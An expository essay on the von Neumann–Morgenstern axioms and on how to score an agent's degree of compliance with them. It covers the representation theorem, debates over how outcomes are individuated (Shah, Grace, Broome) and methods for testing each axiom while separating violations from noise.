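# Measuring how close an agent is to a utility maximiser by its compliance with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

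## What the axioms say and what a degree of compliance could measure

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. It assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, weights each utility by the outcome's probability, and ranks the options by their totals. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a version in 1738, with utility as the subjective value of wealth. The modern version dates from 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern took an agent's preferences between gambles as given and worked out what conditions they must meet for some set of utilities to reproduce them. This short list of conditions is known as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. An agent whose preferences meet all of them ranks gambles exactly as a maximiser of expected utility would.

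Real agents rarely satisfy all the axioms. People violate them in experiments, often in the same direction, so it is natural to ask how closely an agent complies. A compliance score is any number that expresses how nearly an agent's observed choices satisfy the axioms. Whether a higher score means that the agent is closer to being a utility maximiser depends on what the axioms imply when they hold, and on how much of that is still true when they nearly hold.

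### The four axioms

A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome at probability 1, and a lottery can have other lotteries as outcomes. The mixture pA + (1 − p)B gives lottery A with probability p and lottery B otherwise. A ≽ B means the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B means it strictly prefers A to B, and A ~ B means it is indifferent between them.

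Completeness requires that for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can compare any two options, though it may be indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example of someone who can't. Jane has no considered view on whether she would rather be a singer or an astronaut. The two careers are incomparable for her, meaning that she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding a $100 bonus to the singing job would make her prefer it to being an astronaut, and it doesn't.

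Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. An experiment by Kenneth May, which Fishburn (1988) describes in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, shows how easily people violate it. May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The first partner was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. Seventeen students had cyclic preferences, all in the same direction. Each partner beats the next on two of the three attributes, and the third beats the first on two, so anyone who chooses the partner that wins on more attributes will have cyclic preferences.

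Continuity requires that if A ≻ B ≻ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some probability p. Suppose A is gaining $10, B is staying as you are and C is dying. Many people feel that no chance of death, however small, is worth risking for $10, and if they mean it, they violate the axiom. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death. The violation may therefore be more in people's stated preferences than in their choices.

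Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not change which is preferred: for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Violations are easy to produce. In an experiment that Fishburn also describes, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered 95 people $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, and 80% of them took the certain money. When offered a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000, 65% chose the chance of $4,000. More than half chose the $3,000 in the first case and the $4,000 in the second. The second pair is the first pair with each option mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, so nobody who obeys independence can strictly prefer the $3,000 in one case and the $4,000 in the other.

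Lists of the axioms vary, so the number of axioms an agent breaks depends partly on which list is used. Fishburn combines completeness and transitivity into a single ordering axiom. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* keeps them separate and adds a fifth condition, that an agent is indifferent between a lottery over lotteries and the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. The four-axiom version builds this condition into its description of mixtures. An agent with both gaps and cycles in its preferences therefore breaks one axiom on Fishburn's list and two on the textbook's.

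### The theorem, in both directions

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. For a lottery A that gives outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ, and a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, let

EU(A) = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent considers lottery A at least as good as lottery B exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under A as under B.

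It is easy to show that the preferences satisfy the axioms if such a u exists. Any two numbers can be ordered, and the order is transitive, so comparing expected utilities gives completeness and transitivity. Continuity holds because, when B lies strictly between A and C, mixing A and C with probability p = (EU(B) − EU(C)) / (EU(A) − EU(C)) on A gives the same expected utility as B, and this p lies between 0 and 1. Independence holds because the terms in C cancel when we subtract the expected utilities of the two mixtures, leaving p(EU(A) − EU(B)), which has the same sign as EU(A) − EU(B).

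The other direction starts from preferences alone and constructs utilities from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory illustrates this with three holidays. Suppose you like Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and let u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0. Then u(Bangkok) is the probability of Cardiff at which a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is as good to you as a certain trip to Bangkok. Continuity guarantees that there is such a probability, and independence guarantees that there is only one. If it is 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4.

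Independence extends this labelling of outcomes to a ranking of lotteries. Consider a lottery with a 50% chance of Bangkok, a 30% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam. You are indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, so by independence you can swap one for the other inside the lottery without making it better or worse. Only Cardiff and Amsterdam then remain, and the total chance of Cardiff is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 0.675, which is also the lottery's expected utility. The same substitution reduces every lottery to some chance of the best outcome against the worst, and by independence again, a higher chance of the best is better. Bangkok for certain is equivalent to a 0.75 chance of Cardiff, so by transitivity you prefer it to the lottery.

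The choice of 0 and 1 as the utilities of Amsterdam and Cardiff was arbitrary. With u(Amsterdam) = 1 and u(Cardiff) = 5, Bangkok's utility would be 4, still three quarters of the way up, and the ranking of lotteries would be the same. If u represents an agent's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other functions do. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly have different zeros and different units, and neither is more correct. We can compare differences between one agent's utilities (Bangkok is three times as far above Amsterdam as it is below Cardiff), but it is meaningless to call one outcome twice as good as another, or one agent's utilities larger than another's. A score that added up "utility lost" across several agents would therefore depend on the arbitrary unit chosen for each agent.

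### Representation and computation

The theorem is about representing an agent's preferences, and it leaves open how the agent arrives at them. The same u represents any agents with the same preferences, whether they consult a table of answers, follow habits, or actually multiply utilities by probabilities. Nor does u necessarily measure how intensely an agent wants things. For Bernoulli, the sum halfway in utility between $0 and $100 was the one you prefer to $0 as strongly as you prefer $100 to it. For von Neumann and Morgenstern, it is the sum you find as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. As Fishburn stresses, these sums can differ.

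Philosophers have pressed the point further. Jean Hampton, Lyle Zynda, and Christopher Meacham with Jonathan Weisberg all object, in the summary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rational choice, that being representable by a utility function is not the same as having one. An observer can describe one and the same agent as maximising expected utility with orderly degrees of belief, or as failing to maximise it with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. To get from the axioms to the agent's real utilities takes a further premise, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets it out as a separate step: the function that the construction yields is the agent's true utility function. One can make that true by stipulation, by treating utilities as nothing over and above preferences. But then one owes an account of why this description explains more than its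 rivals do. (An observer who may also redescribe the outcomes at will can make any behaviour maximise something, which is why a test has to fix the outcomes first.)

### Ordinal utility and expected utility

People often use "utility maximiser" to mean something much weaker than what the theorem establishes. If an agent has complete and transitive preferences over a finite set of options, the options can be numbered from worst to best so that the agent always picks the available option with the highest number. Such an agent is an ordinal utility maximiser, and its preferences need not satisfy the independence axiom. The set of lotteries is infinite, since probabilities vary continuously, and numbering them in this way requires continuity as well. The economist Gérard Debreu proved the result that covers this case, using a somewhat stronger form of continuity than the one above (roughly, tiny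 changes in a lottery never move it abruptly past another in the ranking).

Independence adds linearity in the probabilities, which justifies taking averages. Ordinal numbers alone don't justify this, because renumbering the prizes without changing their order can change which gamble has the higher average. For example, if one even gamble has prizes numbered 2 and 4 and another has prizes numbered 0 and 5, their averages are 3 and 2.5. Renumbering the top prize from 5 to 10 keeps the prizes in the same order but changes the averages to 3 and 5.

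An agent can have consistent preferences and always maximise without maximising expected utility. Suppose an agent values a chance p of x dollars, and nothing otherwise, at x(p + p²)/2. It prefers a certain $3,000, which it values at 3,000, to an 80% chance of $4,000, which it values at 2,880. But it prefers a 20% chance of $4,000, valued at 480, to a 25% chance of $3,000, valued at 468.75. Most participants in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment made the same pair of choices. The agent's preferences are transitive because it assigns every such lottery a number and picks the highest, but no assignment of utilities to the dollar amounts would make it an expected utility maximiser. It violates independence, which the economist Mark Machina calls the cornerstone of the theory. Passing every test of transitivity therefore doesn't show whether an agent weighs outcomes by their probabilities.

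### No degrees in the theorem

A representing u exists if and only if the axioms hold without exception over the whole infinite set of lotteries. The theorem does not define degrees of compliance, so it does not rank an agent with a single stray preference among a million above one that picks at random. A finite test can refute, but not establish, the hypothesis that an agent satisfies all four axioms.

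Weaker theorems cover agents that satisfy only some of the axioms. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) starts from independence alone, plus the trivial assumption that every option is as good as itself, and shows that this yields a form of expected utility representation. The representation becomes sharper as continuity, completeness and transitivity are added back. Giving up continuity seems to do especially little damage. Fishburn notes that the idea of expected utility survives without it, though values are no longer single real numbers, whereas cycles and failures of independence undermine the idea itself. A scorer can conclude from these results that some axioms matter more than others. But each result requires some combination of axioms to hold perfectly, so none of them applies to an agent that satisfies independence 97% of the time.

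The axioms don't define a degree of compliance, so anyone who supplies one has to decide what it measures. A high score might be evidence for at least three claims: that an agent's preferences lie near those of some expected utility maximiser, that the agent is more rational than one with a lower score, or that it pursues goals more strongly. People often treat these claims as interchangeable, but each needs its own evidence.

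To find how close an agent is to a utility maximiser, we need a measure of distance and a search for the utility function that fits the agent best, and counting violations can't replace these. Fishburn cites an example from the psychologist Duncan Luce of a person who likes coffee without sugar. She can't taste the difference between one grain and two, or between two and three, and so on, but she can taste the difference between none and a spoonful. Her indifference is therefore intransitive all along the scale, and a tester could record thousands of violations. Yet a utility function that falls slowly as sugar is added describes her almost perfectly.

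Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rational choice, raises the opposite problem. A man is attached to a machine with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each step up adds an imperceptible amount of pain and pays him $10,000. He prefers every setting to the one just below it, but he prefers 0 to 1,000, because 1,000 is agony. Reversing just one of these 1,001 preferences, the one for 0 over 1,000, would make them consistent. By that count he is very close to a maximiser, but that maximiser would turn the dial all the way up, and it would be odd to call the man more rational for the resemblance.

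Reading a compliance score as a measure of rationality assumes that rational preferences obey the axioms. The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that leaves it with less than it began with. Suppose you prefer Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff, and you hold a ticket to Amsterdam. You pay a dollar to swap it for a ticket to Bangkok, another dollar to swap Bangkok for Cardiff, and a third to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam. You now have your original ticket and three dollars less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

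Fishburn was unimpressed by the money-pump argument. He thought a sensible person who noticed the pump would stop trading, whatever their preferences, and that someone with cyclic preferences over three options might still choose well by considering mixtures of them. The argument as given applies only to cycles, and whether a pump can be built against incomplete preferences is a separate dispute. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. In 1988 Fishburn reported that theorists worried little about failures of continuity, that many had given up independence as a norm, and that most still held to transitivity, though he himself did not. Anyone who gives the four axioms equal weight in a score is therefore taking a position on these disputes.

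Compliance isn't sufficient for rationality either. Brian Skyrms imagined throwing an infinitely fine dart at a board, where the chance of hitting the exact centre is zero. Someone offers you a deal in which you lose $100 if the dart hits the centre and nothing happens otherwise. Accepting and refusing have the same expected utility, so an expected utility maximiser may accept, even though the deal can only hurt you.

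The axioms are even further from testing goal-directedness, meaning how far an agent's behaviour is explained by its pursuing some outcome across varied circumstances. An agent that is indifferent between everything satisfies all four axioms with a constant utility function, yet it pursues nothing. The made-up agent above, with its (p + p²)/2, breaks independence but still prefers more money to less at any fixed probability above zero, and a better chance of a given prize to a worse one. The size of an agent's utilities also can't show how strongly it cares about an outcome, because the unit of utility is arbitrary and multiplying every utility by a thousand leaves the preferences unchanged. Measuring how strongly an agent pursues an outcome will have to involve blocking its usual route and seeing whether it finds another.

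## Fixing what counts as an outcome before any test

To find a violation of the axioms, a tester has to decide when two choices involve the same outcome. If the outcomes are tea and coffee, someone who takes tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday has reversed a preference. If the outcomes are Monday tea, Monday coffee, Tuesday tea and Tuesday coffee, the two choices have no outcome in common and cannot conflict. The same record of choices can therefore get a poor compliance score or a perfect one, depending on how the tester defines the outcomes.

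### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the extreme version of this point in 2018, in answer to an argument about advanced AI. That argument starts from "coherence arguments", such as the money pump. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), these show that any agent whose preferences break the axioms is open to losses of that kind. A very intelligent agent would presumably avoid them, so it would look to us like an expected utility maximiser. Many people then conclude that it would pursue some goal relentlessly, but Shah rejects this step.

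His argument only requires that an outcome can be a complete history of the world, including everything the agent does. If h* is the history the agent actually produces, we can define a utility function with u(h*) = 1 and u(h) = 0 for every other history h. The agent's behaviour yields a utility of 1, and no other behaviour could yield more, so the agent maximises expected utility. Since h* could have been any history, the same holds for any behaviour. But some behaviour has no goal, so maximising some utility function can't show that an agent has a goal.

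Take a robot that only twitches, because someone has wired a number generator to its motors. Suppose it twitches three times, left (L) or right (R), which allows eight histories, and it produces LRR. Give LRR a utility of 1 and the other seven 0, and the robot has done as well as it possibly could. The choice of numbers hardly matters. All that the observer knows is that LRR came about and seven alternatives didn't, and 5,040 different strict rankings of the eight histories put LRR on top. Nobody has offered the robot a lottery, so continuity and independence never come into it. (If the generator is truly random, LRR had only a one in eight chance of happening, and a robot that wanted LRR would have done better to twitch that way on purpose. The observer can then give all eight histories the same utility, and any way of twitching is as good as any other.)

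A robot that tries to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply and stock up on spare parts. Shah's robot is quite different. It will twitch until it breaks, and an observer who accepts the construction would conclude that it wanted to break at exactly that moment.

### States of the world and counterfactual choices

One reply to Shah is to restrict outcomes to states of the world, meaning snapshots that leave out how the world got there, but this rules out no behaviour until the same states come up in more than one choice. The restriction does exclude Shah's utility function, which assigns different utilities to histories that end in the same state. But suppose a left twitch turns on a red lamp and a right twitch a green one, and the outcome is which lamp is on at the end. If the tester observes only one twitch, to the left, then u(red) = 1 and u(green) =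 0 explain it just as simply as Shah's function did.

Suppose the tester swaps the wires and tries again. The robot twitches left as before, but this time the green lamp comes on. If it strictly preferred red to green the first time, it has now acted against that preference. Shah concedes that expected utility maximisation is no longer an empty description once we know what an agent would do in other circumstances. He doesn't think this weakens his argument, because he was responding to people who infer danger from intelligence alone, without that knowledge.

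Counterfactual choices and the restriction to states work only in combination, however. If outcomes are histories, then "green lamp, after the wires were swapped" differs from "green lamp, before the wires were swapped", and a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot would do in each circumstance fits every trial. Even with both replies in place, an observer can say that the robot is indifferent between the lamps. To rule that out, the tester could make a right twitch charge the battery as well, and see whether the robot still twitches left. But this counts against the robot only if we assume that it wants a charged battery, so the test needs some assumption about what the agent values that the axioms don't supply.

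Restricting outcomes to states also excludes reasonable preferences. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a traveller who pays to get to Paris and then pays to get back. If outcomes are locations, she has spent money to end up where she started, like the holder of the Amsterdam ticket in the money pump. But she wanted to visit Paris and then come home. A utility function over states can represent that wish only if the states include a record of where she has been, and states with a complete enough record are equivalent to histories.

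### Prediction and real preferences

Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's construction but thinks it misses a connection between coherence and goals. The observer derives the robot's utility function from its twitches, so the function doesn't help predict the next one. For Fernandez, a system is goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected utility maximiser. "Best" might mean easiest to compute. For example, it is much easier to predict a chess program by asking which move would win than by working through its code on paper. "Best" might also mean shortest. A program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that simulates the whole world and selects the action with the highest utility, and it predicts a constantly twitching robot equally well. If the robot twitches irregularly, a utility function still doesn't shorten the description, because singling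 out one sequence of a thousand left or right twitches generally takes a thousand binary digits, whether we list the twitches or specify the history that the robot supposedly wants.

Shah objects that the result of Fernandez's test may reflect the observer more than the system. For many people, the best way to predict their laptop is to suppose that it wants things, but this is no reason for them to worry that it will take over the world. The objection applies less to the version based on program length, which doesn't depend on what the observer knows, but there is no general method for finding the shortest program. A tester can still use the idea more modestly, by requiring that a utility function fitted to some of an agent's choices predict others. A function that needs a new outcome for each new choice can't do this.

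Grace's objection to Shah is that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, not on whether an observer can think up preferences that would explain its behaviour. In her example, an assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user would end up paying $6 for evenings only, when $5 would have bought an ordinary membership. The program may just like agreeing to things, in which case it is coherent. But if it really wants the user to have a membership, a better membership, and money, and weights these wants differently in different comparisons, then it is incoherent and has a reason to change, even though its behaviour fits some utility function.

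Grace uses an example to suggest that agents can have different preferences even when they behave the same way. Two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we would expect the second to drive off once the argument is settled. This seems worth taking seriously as a reply to Shah, because it separates being coherent from being describable as coherent. It helps a tester who sees only choices less, and Grace grants that it isn't obvious what inside an agent would count as a preference.

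Grace goes on to guess that pressure towards coherence is also pressure towards goals. She thinks a creature that is indifferent to exchanging anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to start caring strongly about a particular sequence of trades. AI Impacts notes that the pressure has an effect only if an agent can detect its inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, treats the loss as a reason to reform, and can change its preferences. Shah has little objection to the argument for agents that already care about fairly simple things, but he claims that we can't infer from coherence alone that an agent cares about anything.

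Grace also mentions a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day. She doesn't consider it incoherent, and she is right if it cares about the day. But a tester who records only "red ball" and "blue ball" will find it inconsistent. Whether it violates the axioms depends on whether a red ball on a Tuesday counts as a different outcome from a red ball on another day.

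### Splitting outcomes until the cycle disappears

Philosophers were arguing about this problem long before Shah. John Broome's *Weighing goods* (1991) discusses a man called Maurice, and Mamou's *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018) reconstructs the case. Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences seem to violate transitivity. Maurice replies that we have misdescribed his options, because staying at home makes him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. If we call staying at home Hm when the alternative is mountaineering (M) and Hr when it is Rome (R), his preferences are Hr ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hm, which contain no cycle.

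Maurice's excuse is fairly plausible, but we can split outcomes in the same way without any excuse. Suppose we label each option with the alternative it was paired with. Three options form three pairs, which gives six labelled outcomes, each occurring in only one pair. A cycle needs outcomes that occur in more than one pair, so none can arise. The same holds for n options, which give n(n − 1) labelled outcomes. If we may split outcomes as finely as we like, transitivity no longer rules anything out, which Broome calls the emptiness problem.

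Independence can be treated similarly. The French economist Allais devised two choices, with amounts in millions of francs. In the first, you can have 100 for certain, or a lottery with a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, you can have an 11% chance of 100 or a 10% chance of 500. Allais thought it reasonable to prefer the certain 100 in the first and the 10% chance of 500 in the second. No utility function over amounts of money fits both preferences, because both choices depend on whether 0.11u(100) is greater than 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

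Now suppose that winning nothing is worse when you could have had 100 for certain, because you would regret it. Let u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 1.2, and let winning nothing with regret have a utility of −2. In the first choice, the lottery is worth 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.02 = 0.99, so you take the certain 100, which is worth 1. In the second, the chance of 500 is worth 0.12 and the chance of 100 is worth 0.11, so you take the chance of 500. Allais's choices therefore maximise expected utility when regret counts as part of the outcome.

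Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, argue that rescues like this one usually achieve very little. They often preserve the axiom only because no choice could violate it under the new description. Baccelli and Mongin find the same triviality in rescues of menu-dependent choice, where what an agent picks depends on what else is on offer. They also complain that people tend to redescribe outcomes incompletely and without using the rest of decision theory. When they develop the regret explanation using existing theories of regret and disappointment, they find that it can preserve the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both. The numbers above fit two choices but don't provide a general theory of how regret affects choices.

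Wolfgang Schwarz is more sympathetic to rich outcomes. He would keep the simple expected utility rule and constrain the utility function, though he allows that for some applications it may be more convenient to define utility over material goods alone and revise the rule. He finds it unfortunate that both projects are called "expected utility theory". The shared name makes scores harder to compare, because an agent with Allais's preferences violates independence if outcomes are material goods alone but may satisfy it if outcomes are richer.

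### Broome's rule

As Mamou reports it, Broome's rule is to count two outcomes as distinct if and only if the difference between them would justify a preference. If fear of looking like a coward gives Maurice no good reason to care which kind of staying at home he gets, then Hr and Hm are the same outcome, and his preferences are cyclic after all. Broome also considers keeping Hr and Hm apart and requiring Maurice to be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference. Maurice's ranking is then transitive, but it breaks this requirement by placing Hr above Hm. He is irrational under both versions, but a tester who counts only violations of the four axioms would detect this only under the first.

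Under this rule, all eight of the twitching robot's histories count as one outcome, because it is hard to see what could make it rational to prefer LRR to RLR. The robot never had a choice between different outcomes, so its perfect score is no evidence that it is close to a utility maximiser.

The problem with Broome's rule is that somebody has to decide which preferences are rational. Much of the appeal of the axioms is that they seem to avoid this, because they restrict how preferences fit together and leave what to prefer up to the agent. David Hume held that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Mamou uses the name "moderate Humeanism" for the view that any preferences are acceptable as long as they are consistent with one another. Broome's rule is incompatible with that view because it forbids some individual preferences.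 *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome 1993, quoted by Mamou) concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". An extreme Humean accepts any pattern of preferences, so there would be no violations to score.

James Dreier tried to find a middle way by asking about a choice that nobody could offer Maurice. If Maurice would prefer staying at home, with Rome as the rejected alternative, to mountaineering, Dreier counts his excuse as sincere and him as rational. Mamou thinks this test classes some rational people as irrational. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She loves skiing, loves Rome even more, and gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She would rather go mountaineering than stay at home whatever the alternative, so she fails Dreier's test, yet her choices make as much sense as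 Maurice's. On Mamou's view, answers to such questions may be evidence of what an agent cares about, but they can't settle whether it is rational.

Mamou proposes that standard decision theory assumes a description that captures everything relevant to the agent, and doesn't cover whether a given description does so. This suggests that we should distinguish outcomes wherever the agent does, instead of following Broome's rule. This standard seems better for a score meant to measure how close an agent is to some expected utility maximiser, because foolish tastes don't make anyone less of a maximiser. The case for Broome's rule is stronger if the score is meant to measure how rational an agent is, but the tester will then have to defend the rule's value judgements. Two testers who disagree about whether pride is a good reason for climbing mountains will give Maurice different scores.

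### Fixing the description in advance

Neither standard is much use if the tester applies it after looking at the results. In almost any violation, some feature sets one choice apart from the others, and a tester who wants a high score can usually find it. So before the first choice, the tester should list the outcomes and the features that may distinguish them, and treat everything else as irrelevant. The same distinctions should apply to every option. If staying at home counts as two different outcomes depending on what else was available, then going to Rome and going mountaineering should each be divided in the same way.

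Each permitted distinction also needs a justification that doesn't depend on the choices under test. The agent must at least be able to detect the difference. The tester might also point to what the agent has said it cares about, or to other choices in which the same feature made a difference. Which distinctions to allow also depends on who will use the score. Grace observes that if you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI system buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together could have done better. The system may be perfectly consistent if a ball bought on a Tuesday counts as a separate outcome, but you would want to know how it does when the day is ignored.

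Finally, the tester should report the score under at least one coarser and one finer description of the outcomes, and state how many violations were possible under each. Suppose an agent chooses between every pair of five holidays, once on a weekday and once at the weekend. On weekdays it ranks the holidays in one order, and at weekends in the opposite order. If the outcomes are the five holidays, the agent has reversed all ten of its preferences. If weekday and weekend holidays are different outcomes, there are twenty sets of three to check for cycles, ten for each time of the week, and none contains a cycle. If the description of each holiday also includes the alternative it was offered against, there are forty outcomes and no sets of three to check, so any agent would get a perfect score.

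In this example, the coarse description shows that the agent is unreliable across the week, and the finer one shows that the day explains all of the unreliability. Reporting a single number would have left out one of these facts. If the day had not been on the list of permitted distinctions, the tester could still have proposed it as an explanation afterwards, but would have had to test it on new choices before using it to raise the score.

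## Testing each axiom and separating violations from noise

Once the outcomes are fixed, a tester can test each axiom separately. All four tests use choices between two lotteries, and an agent that answers the same question differently at different times will appear to break several axioms at once. The tester therefore has to find out how stable the individual answers are before interpreting any pattern in them.

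### A test for each axiom

The tester starts with completeness, offering each pair of lotteries several times. The tester lists A first half the time and B first the other half, with other questions in between so that the agent can't just repeat an answer it remembers. An agent that always takes the first option will choose A and B equally often. This doesn't show a preference between the lotteries, so the tester shouldn't use that pair as evidence about the other axioms. The test can only reveal a violation of completeness if the agent may decline to choose. When the tester forces a choice, the data satisfy completeness whatever the agent's preferences, as Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) point out in *Transitivity of Preferences*. If the agent keeps declining a pair even though it loses something by doing so, it may be violating completeness, but the tester needs further tests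 to tell incomparability from indifference.

To test transitivity, the tester offers the agent every pair from a set of three lotteries. Choosing A over B, B over C and C over A is a violation. So is choosing A over B and B over C and then declining to choose between A and C. With five lotteries there are ten pairs and ten sets of three, and each set can form a cycle in either direction. Arbitrary lotteries may never produce a cycle, so researchers choose three for which a rival theory predicts one, as *Testing Transitivity* (2021) describes.

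The tester should also record which answers produce the cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine an agent choosing among 102 options, numbered 0 to 101, that prefers higher numbers to lower ones with one exception. If it prefers 0 to 2, there is one cycle. If it prefers 0 to 101 instead, there are 100 cycles, one through each number in between. In both cases, changing one answer would restore a perfect ranking.

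To test continuity, the tester needs three lotteries with A ≻ B ≻ C, and offers B against the mixture pA + (1 − p)C while raising p from 0 to 1 in small steps. An agent that satisfies all four axioms takes B at first and the mixture once p passes a single switching point. In the holiday example, where Bangkok had a utility of 3/4, the traveller switches from Bangkok to the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam at p = 3/4. If someone instead takes the lottery at p = 0.6 and goes back to Bangkok at p = 0.7, they have treated a 60% chance of Cardiff as at least as good as a 70% chance, which violates transitivity or independence rather than continuity.

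Continuity fails only if there is no switching point, for instance because the agent prefers B at every p below 1. No finite set of choices can show this. If the agent still takes B at p = 0.999, its switching point may be 0.9995, and finer steps always leave some values below 1 untested. More elaborate tests have the same problem, because over any finite list of lotteries, an agent that puts survival before any amount of money will make the same choices as one that trades the two off but gives death a low enough utility. A sweep is still worth running to estimate the utility of B and check for a single switch, but the tester can't score the agent as passing or failing continuity.

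Testing independence requires two pairs of lotteries. The tester offers A against B, then mixes each with the same third lottery in the same proportion and offers the mixtures. An agent violates independence if it strictly prefers A in the first pair and the mixture containing B in the second. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, also use a version in which both pairs are mixtures and only the third lottery changes. The tester can present a mixture in two stages or, as Nielsen and Rehbeck do, as a single lottery with the final probabilities. An agent may respond differently to the two forms, and in the two-stage form a failure to multiply probabilities could be mistaken for a violation of independence.

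### The common-ratio effect

In the standard test of this kind, from Kahneman and Tversky, people choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, then between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The ratio of the two winning probabilities is the same in both pairs, so economists call the usual pattern of answers the common-ratio effect.

To derive the contradiction, let u(0) = 0. An expected utility maximiser who strictly prefers the certain 3,000 has

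u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000).

If the same agent strictly prefers the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second pair, it has

0.2 u(4,000) > 0.25 u(3,000).

Multiplying the second inequality by four gives 0.8 u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first. No values of u(3,000) and u(4,000) satisfy both inequalities, however much or little the agent dislikes risk.

*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (Chambers and Echenique, 2026) reports that 82% of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents took the certain 3,000 and 83% took the 20% chance of 4,000. Fishburn gives 80% and 65% for the same choices. The higher figures seem to belong to a different problem in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, with prizes of 2,400 and 2,500, so Fishburn's are probably correct. In both sets of figures, the majority preference switched from the 3,000 prize to the 4,000 prize.

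The violation can be slight even when the pattern is common. Chambers and Echenique work through the example with cumulative prospect theory, which replaces probabilities with decision weights, using values that other economists had estimated from experiments. An agent with these preferences makes the usual pair of choices. But if the 25% chance of 3,000 is raised to 27%, the agent prefers it to the 20% chance of 4,000, and the conflict with its first choice disappears. A tester can measure the violation by holding the 20% chance of 4,000 fixed and raising the chance of 3,000 until the agent switches. An expected utility maximiser who prefers the certain 3,000 in the first pair will switch before 25%. This agent switches between 25% and 27%, at most two percentage points above that limit.

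### Errors, indifference and changing preferences

An agent that chooses A over B and later chooses B over A may have made a mistake, changed its mind, or been indifferent between the two. Any of these can look like a violation of transitivity or independence without being one.

Random mistakes are the easiest kind of noise to allow for. Suppose an agent has a transitive ranking but gives the wrong answer with probability e, independently each time. Two answers to the same question will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). When the agent compares each pair in a set of three lotteries, it can produce a cycle in two ways. It can get only the comparison between the best and the worst wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)², or get only that comparison right, which has probability e²(1 − e). These add up to e(1 − e), half the probability that two answers to the same question differ. An agent that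 errs 10% of the time will therefore reverse 18% of its answers on a second asking and produce cycles in 9% of sets of three. If an agent reverses 18% of its answers but produces cycles in 30% of sets, the tester needs an explanation other than independent mistakes.

This is only a rough benchmark, because agents err more often when two lotteries are nearly equally good. The tester can add a few pairs in which one lottery is plainly better, with a higher chance of a good prize and a lower chance of nothing. An agent that wants money must prefer the better one, so choosing the other is a mistake. The error rate on these easy pairs probably understates the rate on hard ones.

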